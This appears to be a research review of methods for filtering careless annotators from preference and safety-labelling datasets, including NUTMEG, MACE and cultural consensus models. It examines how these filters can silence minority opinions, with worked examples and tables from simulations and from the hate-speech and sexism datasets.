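A method that upweights high losses gives little weight to people who always choose A. They still do some harm by raising A's win rate from 78% to 83% and making the minority look smaller than it is. People who always choose B look worse served than the real minority by both measures. Subtracting each person's own best loss makes this worse, because fixed answers are perfectly predictable, so their best loss is zero and nothing is subtracted.

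The same problem affects clustering. Minimising the largest regret protects against random clickers, whose regret is zero, but it would prioritise people who always choose B, because they appear to have an extremely strong preference. These people are also hard to separate from the minority when each person answers only a few questions. With seven comparisons, the median in the filtered Chatbot Arena data, a real minority member has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of choosing B every time.

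A rater can call everything "safe" without reading, but in comparisons with shuffled order, someone who always clicks the response on the left will choose A only about half the time. This habit is easy to see if the dataset stores the order, because someone who really prefers long replies would have less than a 1% chance of picking the left-hand response in all of seven shuffled comparisons. Choosing B consistently requires a rule that depends on the text, such as picking the longer reply, and neither dataset measures how common such rules are.

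### The nearest evidence on chatbot responses

No one seems to have run a similar test on comparisons of chatbot responses. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept both several answers per question and the answers of people marked as careless. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two of the main sources of split preference judgements, do not mark careless annotators. Cheats were identified in a set of crowdsourced preference tests from 2011, but its first author told Fleisig and colleagues that the data no longer exist.

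Developers nevertheless filter preference data by agreement. HelpSteer2-Preference keeps the three most similar annotations for each task, and some researchers exclude individual comparisons with high losses when training language models. Neither practice identifies careless annotators, and the DICES-350 and survey results suggest that both probably discard some sincere opinions, though how many is unknown.

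The PRISM ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined come closer because participants scored chatbot answers, though the analysis did not use choices between pairs. In 44 cases, a participant rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these cases involved no real preference, often because the exchange was too trivial to prompt one. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

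These are judgements about motives, and the sample contains only large differences, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general. They still suggest that a person who is careful elsewhere can give careless-looking answers. Removing whole annotators would not fix this. In the other dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers could not have screened out inconsistent people in advance.

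Filters could depend less on agreement if they used other kinds of evidence. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of safety ratings for generated images, combines attention checks with working time, consistency and written comments. Researchers then inspected suspicious cases by hand and could keep a person's ratings because of a thoughtful comment, which gave people with unusual views a way to show that they were paying attention.

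Each of these signals also has weaknesses. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 41.5% of workers said they do other things until a task's minimum time has passed. Another 22.4% said that requesters had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. The researchers found compulsory written answers the easiest way to spot spam, but they warn that this will become harder as workers use language models. They cite an estimate that between 33% and 46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarising task had used them by 2023.

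## Estimating group opinion and annotator care together: NUTMEG

The filters tested on DICES-350 and the survey compare every annotator with a single consensus, so they can penalise a careful member of a minority group as heavily as a careless annotator. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead compares each annotator with their own group. It estimates each group's opinions and each annotator's care at the same time, but it needs each annotator's group as input.

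### A true label for each group

NUTMEG assumes that labels arise in three steps:

1. Each group has a true label for each item. Before any answers come in, all labels count as equally likely.
2. On each item, annotator j pays attention with probability θ_j, which is that person's competence.
3. An attentive annotator reports the true label of their own group. An inattentive one draws a label from a personal spam pattern, ξ_j, such as always answering "safe" or picking at random.

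The probability that annotator j gives the label a is therefore

θ_j × (1 if a is the true label for j's group, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

The data contain only the annotators' labels, so NUTMEG estimates each group's true labels, along with the competences and spam patterns, that best explain them. An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who otherwise picks between two labels at random gives the group's true label 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5).

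MACE follows the same steps but assumes each item has one true label for everybody. In the constructed dataset where every item is divisive, NUTMEG with correct group labels gives minority members a competence of 0.8, while MACE gives them zero, the same as random clickers.

Competence still measures agreement, but only with people in the same group. If two members both have competence θ and otherwise click at random, they agree (1 + θ²)/2 of the time, which is 82% when θ is 0.8. NUTMEG therefore needs several people from the same group to judge the same item. If only one person does, every value of θ fits a random-looking set of answers equally well. Developers could not apply the model to PRISM or Chatbot Arena without changes, because people there write their own prompts. MultiPref would suit it better because it has several judgements per pair.

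NUTMEG also shares no information between groups, except when it fills in labels for items a group did not judge. Each annotator belongs to one group, and the model treats the groups' true labels as independent, so the rest of the fitting is equivalent to fitting MACE to each group separately. To fill in a group's missing label, NUTMEG finds other items on which the remaining groups have the same estimated labels, and averages that group's estimates for those items.

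### Simulated annotators

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true opinions. They created 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item was labelled by five annotators, so each annotator labelled about 17 items on average. (The paper also reports more than 20 items per annotator, which can't be right for 2,500 labels.) They varied the share of divisive items from 0 to 100% and the average share of careless answers from 0 to 25%.

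As the groups disagreed more, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related models continued to recover the majority's opinions but increasingly got the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as careless answers rose from 0 to 25%. Its estimates of competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

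These are good results, but the simulation closely matches the model. Attentive annotators always gave their group's label, and careless answers were random. No simulated annotator answered in a fixed pattern, the kind of carelessness that the filters handled worst.

The correlations also can't show how badly MACE underrates the minority as a whole, because a correlation doesn't change if a model rates every minority member too low by the same amount. Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference between the correlations for majority and minority members, and they take this to illustrate how MACE can lead a developer to underrate good annotators.

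NUTMEG overestimated the share of divisive items when the true share was very low and underestimated it when the true share was very high. Careless answers made both errors worse. This is understandable, because on about three quarters of the items at most one of the five annotators came from the minority. If that person clicked at random and contradicted the majority, there was no other minority answer to compare theirs with.

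A second simulation varied the minority's size and the number of annotators per item. In it, 10% of the answers were careless and a fifth of the items were divisive. The table shows how accurately NUTMEG estimated the minority's opinions.

| Annotators per item | 10% minority | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
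| 7 | 79% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of the items, so always giving the minority the majority's label would be right about 80% of the time, which is a useful baseline for the left-hand columns. For a 10% minority, NUTMEG does worse than this baseline until each item has nine annotators.

This is probably because NUTMEG makes too little use of what the groups have in common. With three annotators per item and a 10% minority, 73% of items have no minority annotator. Guessing at random on those and being right on 95% of the rest would give an accuracy of 62%, the same as in the table. The step that fills in missing labels should have done better than guessing, since the majority's label is usually right for the minority too, but it seems to have added little.

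Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group judges enough items, instead of only collecting more answers overall. This is sensible when recruiters know who belongs to which group. When they don't, collecting more answers overall may be the only option, and the table shows how many a small minority would need.

### Ratings of politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records annotators' age, education, gender and race. They reduced the five-point ratings to two labels and left out any group that supplied 5% or less of the annotations. They then ran NUTMEG separately for each demographic category and trained a language model to predict each group's labels. They compared it with models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or every individual annotation.

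The test compared the predictions with the spread of labels that each group's members gave in a new set of annotators. On politeness, the NUTMEG version did significantly better than all three alternatives when the groups were defined by age, education or gender, but not when they were defined by race. On offensiveness, no method did significantly better than any other.

Ivey and colleagues attribute the second result to a lack of systematic differences between the demographic groups. In the offensiveness examples they read, most of the disagreement seemed to come from other things, such as whether an annotator minds swearing in a compliment. People who mind swearing are a preference group in the sense used here, but age, education, gender and race didn't identify them.

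The politeness result shows that group labels were useful, but it doesn't show how much the estimates of care contributed. The models trained on majority votes and on MACE's labels each made a single prediction for everybody, while the NUTMEG version made one for each group. A majority vote within each group would have been a fairer comparison, because it uses the same groups without estimating annotators' care.

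### Inferring the groups from the same answers

NUTMEG's main limitation is that it needs a group label for every annotator. Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups inferred from annotators' behaviour could replace recorded ones. They did not test this, partly because clustering errors would have made NUTMEG's own performance harder to judge.

The method they point to comes from *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024). It trains a network to predict how each annotator will label each text, then clusters the network's internal representations. In the best version on a dataset about media bias, 7 of the 19 clusters differed noticeably from the whole dataset in political make-up, and 4 did in education. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.53, just above the 0.5 that Vitsakis and colleagues treat as moderate separation. Without a step that compresses the representations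 before clustering, the score was 0.01, so the apparent separation depends heavily on that step. The method clusters single annotations, so one person's answers could fall into several clusters, whereas NUTMEG requires each person to belong to one group.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster annotators directly. For datasets with one label per item, they calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators and group those who agree most, assuming that agreement suggests a shared perspective. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, this sorted eleven annotators into three clusters. Across 40 datasets, they report better classification than with majority voting or individual models. However, they scored the results against majority-vote labels, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the clusters preserved minority opinions.

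Either method would form groups from the same answers that NUTMEG then uses to judge how careful each annotator is. The constructed dataset shows why this is a problem. Suppose a fifth of the items are divisive and the ten careless annotators always pick the longer response, without misclicks. The longer response is B on divisive items, and A half the time on the others. The display order is shuffled, so a habit of clicking left or right can't explain their choices. The table gives the competence NUTMEG would assign to each kind of annotator, depending on which group the length-pickers are placed in.

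| Groups | Majority | Minority | Length-pickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truth for everybody, as in MACE | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Length-pickers grouped with the majority | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Length-pickers grouped with the minority | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Length-pickers in their own group | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A perfect clustering method would separate the length-pickers from everyone else, as in the last row. NUTMEG would then rate the length-pickers as the most competent annotators in the dataset, because they never contradict each other.

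The third row shows that recorded groups don't always prevent this. If all ten length-pickers belong to the minority's demographic group, they make up half of it. Their answers are more consistent than those of the careful half, so the model estimates that the group's true preference is the longer response and that the careful members are mostly guessing.

NUTMEG allows two explanations for people who always give the same label, such as "safe". Either "safe" is their group's true label on every item, or they aren't trying and their spam pattern is "always safe". With two possible labels, the second explanation fits each item twice as well, because the first gives "safe" only a 50% chance of being the true label. In principle, the model can therefore identify such a group as careless.

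But the fitting procedure may not reach that result. Suppose ten people always answer "safe" and form their own group. If expectation–maximisation starts with a competence of 0.5 and an even spam pattern, the first round raises their estimated competence to 0.67 and changes their spam pattern to "always safe". After that the estimate hardly changes, because the model now predicts the same answers whether or not they are paying attention. NUTMEG uses a related procedure, variational Bayes, which might reach a different estimate.

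Random clickers are easier to recognise, because they don't agree with each other on new items. But when each person has given only a few answers, clustering can make random clickers appear to agree. If the 1,000 coin-tossers in the earlier clustering example had all judged the same seven pairs, NUTMEG would give them an average competence of 0.31, although the true value is zero. Clustering people on half of their answers and estimating competence from the other half would remove this error, but it wouldn't lower the length-pickers' scores.

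### Models that infer both at once

Anthropologists have worked on a similar problem in cultural consensus theory, which estimates a community's shared beliefs and how well each member knows them. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the theory to language models and illustrates how circular the estimate can be. It first calculates how strongly each respondent shares the main pattern of agreement in the data, and treats the result as that respondent's cultural competence. It then estimates the consensus by averaging the answers, giving more competent respondents more weight. The people who agree with each other most therefore have the most influence on the standard used to measure everyone.

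Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, extend the theory to several cultures and infer who belongs to each one. This comes close to what Ivey and colleagues propose. After a transformation of the rating scale, person i's rating of item k is

a_i × (T_k + error) + b_i

where T_k is the rating on which i's culture agrees. The typical size of the error is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. The constants a_i and b_i describe how someone uses the scale, such as avoiding its ends or marking everything high. The model estimates all of these from the ratings, and it doesn't need to be told how many cultures there are. It also predicts each culture's opinion from a neural network's representation of the item, so it can apply what it learns to new items. This would be a real advantage for preference data, where few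 people judge the same pair.

The scale constants also help with one kind of carelessness. Someone who gives everything the same rating can have an a_i close to zero, so the model can fit their ratings without adding a culture. Carelessness is harder to handle when people share a shortcut. In a study of humour, people who rated longer jokes higher without reading them could form their own culture, and the model would rate their competence as high because their errors were small. Gürkan and Suchow report that the model predicts consensus better than earlier versions and works with sparse data. But better prediction doesn't rule out a false group, because ratings based on a simple shortcut are easy to predict.

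According to Belay and colleagues, Venanzi and colleagues proposed a model in 2014 that sorts crowd workers into communities while estimating the workers' reliability and a single set of true labels. This can help when groups of workers make similar errors, but the model isn't meant to preserve conflicting opinions.

At the other extreme, a method can treat every annotator as a separate group. Other people's answers then can't show whether a label was a mistake, so Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, use the loss instead. Their network has one output per annotator and partly replaces high-loss labels with its own predictions. They recognise that high losses tend to go with minority opinions, so they add a setting for how much the network's prediction counts. On a hate-speech dataset, 55% of the low-loss labels matched the majority, compared with 49% of the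 high-loss labels. The difference is small, and it doesn't show which high-loss labels were mistakes.

### Disputed posts about hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether giving each annotator a separate output helps a classifier on posts where people disagree. It used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and about half of the posts had a split vote. The study compared three classifiers. One was trained on the majority label and another on the proportions of the three votes. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged them to make its prediction.

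| Trained on | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | Predictions matching a minority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| Proportions of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| Each annotator separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 30.7% |

The per-annotator model did best on unanimous posts and worst on disputed ones, but it may still have learned what individual annotators think. Averaging its outputs combines the annotators' opinions again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, and the usual accuracy score counts a correct prediction of a dissenting label as an error. A better test would compare each output with the label given by the annotator it represents.

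The paper reports that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label. That figure seems to count every prediction that didn't match a minority label. If accuracy was scored against the majority label, only 55% to 58% of predictions matched it, and roughly another 12% to 15% matched no annotator's label. The models' predictions still matched the majority label about twice as often as a minority label.

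The dataset also contains some evidence about care, because annotators highlighted the words that justified their choice. Of the disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% were split between hate speech and offensive, with nobody choosing normal. If labels were purely random, only a quarter of disputed posts would split this way. On these posts, pairs of annotators who chose different labels shared on average 59% of the words either had highlighted. Pairs who chose the same label shared 57%, and the difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

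Muhumuza and colleagues infer that many people read the same content but set different thresholds for hate speech. This inference is more convincing than one from labels alone, because someone who clicked at random would have little reason to highlight the relevant words. But a slur is easy to spot, and an annotator could highlight it without thinking much about the label. The researchers also accept that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

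### Whether a minority label has a defensible reason

Another way to check a minority label is to ask whether there is a good reason for it. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) did this for two datasets of posts about sexism. For 100 disputed posts from each, an expert judged whether the minority label was a valid point of view or an arbitrary choice with no logical justification. GPT-3.5 was given the same question, and its answers agreed with the expert's 87% of the time.

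By this standard, 69% of the disagreements in the GE dataset and 76% in the EDOS dataset were valid. In GE, people often disagreed about compliments based on gender, which some readers find kind and others sexist. In EDOS, most of the valid disagreements arose because annotators had to choose one label when several fitted. Their labels were reasonable, but these disagreements don't indicate a lasting difference in opinion.

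Chance could also account for much of the agreement between the expert and GPT-3.5. If each independently called about 72% of labels valid, they would agree about 60% of the time. Both also judged the labels without knowing the annotators' reasons, which can make random clicks look like sincere opinions. Zhang and colleagues' reading of split preferences has the same problem.

One example shows how lenient this standard can be. A man writes that he is glad his wife isn't like a woman he calls crazy. Two annotators saw no sexism, and the third labelled the post a backhanded compliment. The explanation given for the third label is that the man praises his wife to belittle the other woman. That reading is possible, but the annotator could also have clicked the wrong category.

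Explanations written by the annotators themselves would be better evidence. Ivey and colleagues mention a method from Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) that uses such explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement. It requires more work from annotators and can't be applied to existing datasets that lack them. It would also need to collect the explanations carefully, since most people in Wu's experiment could justify a choice they had never made.
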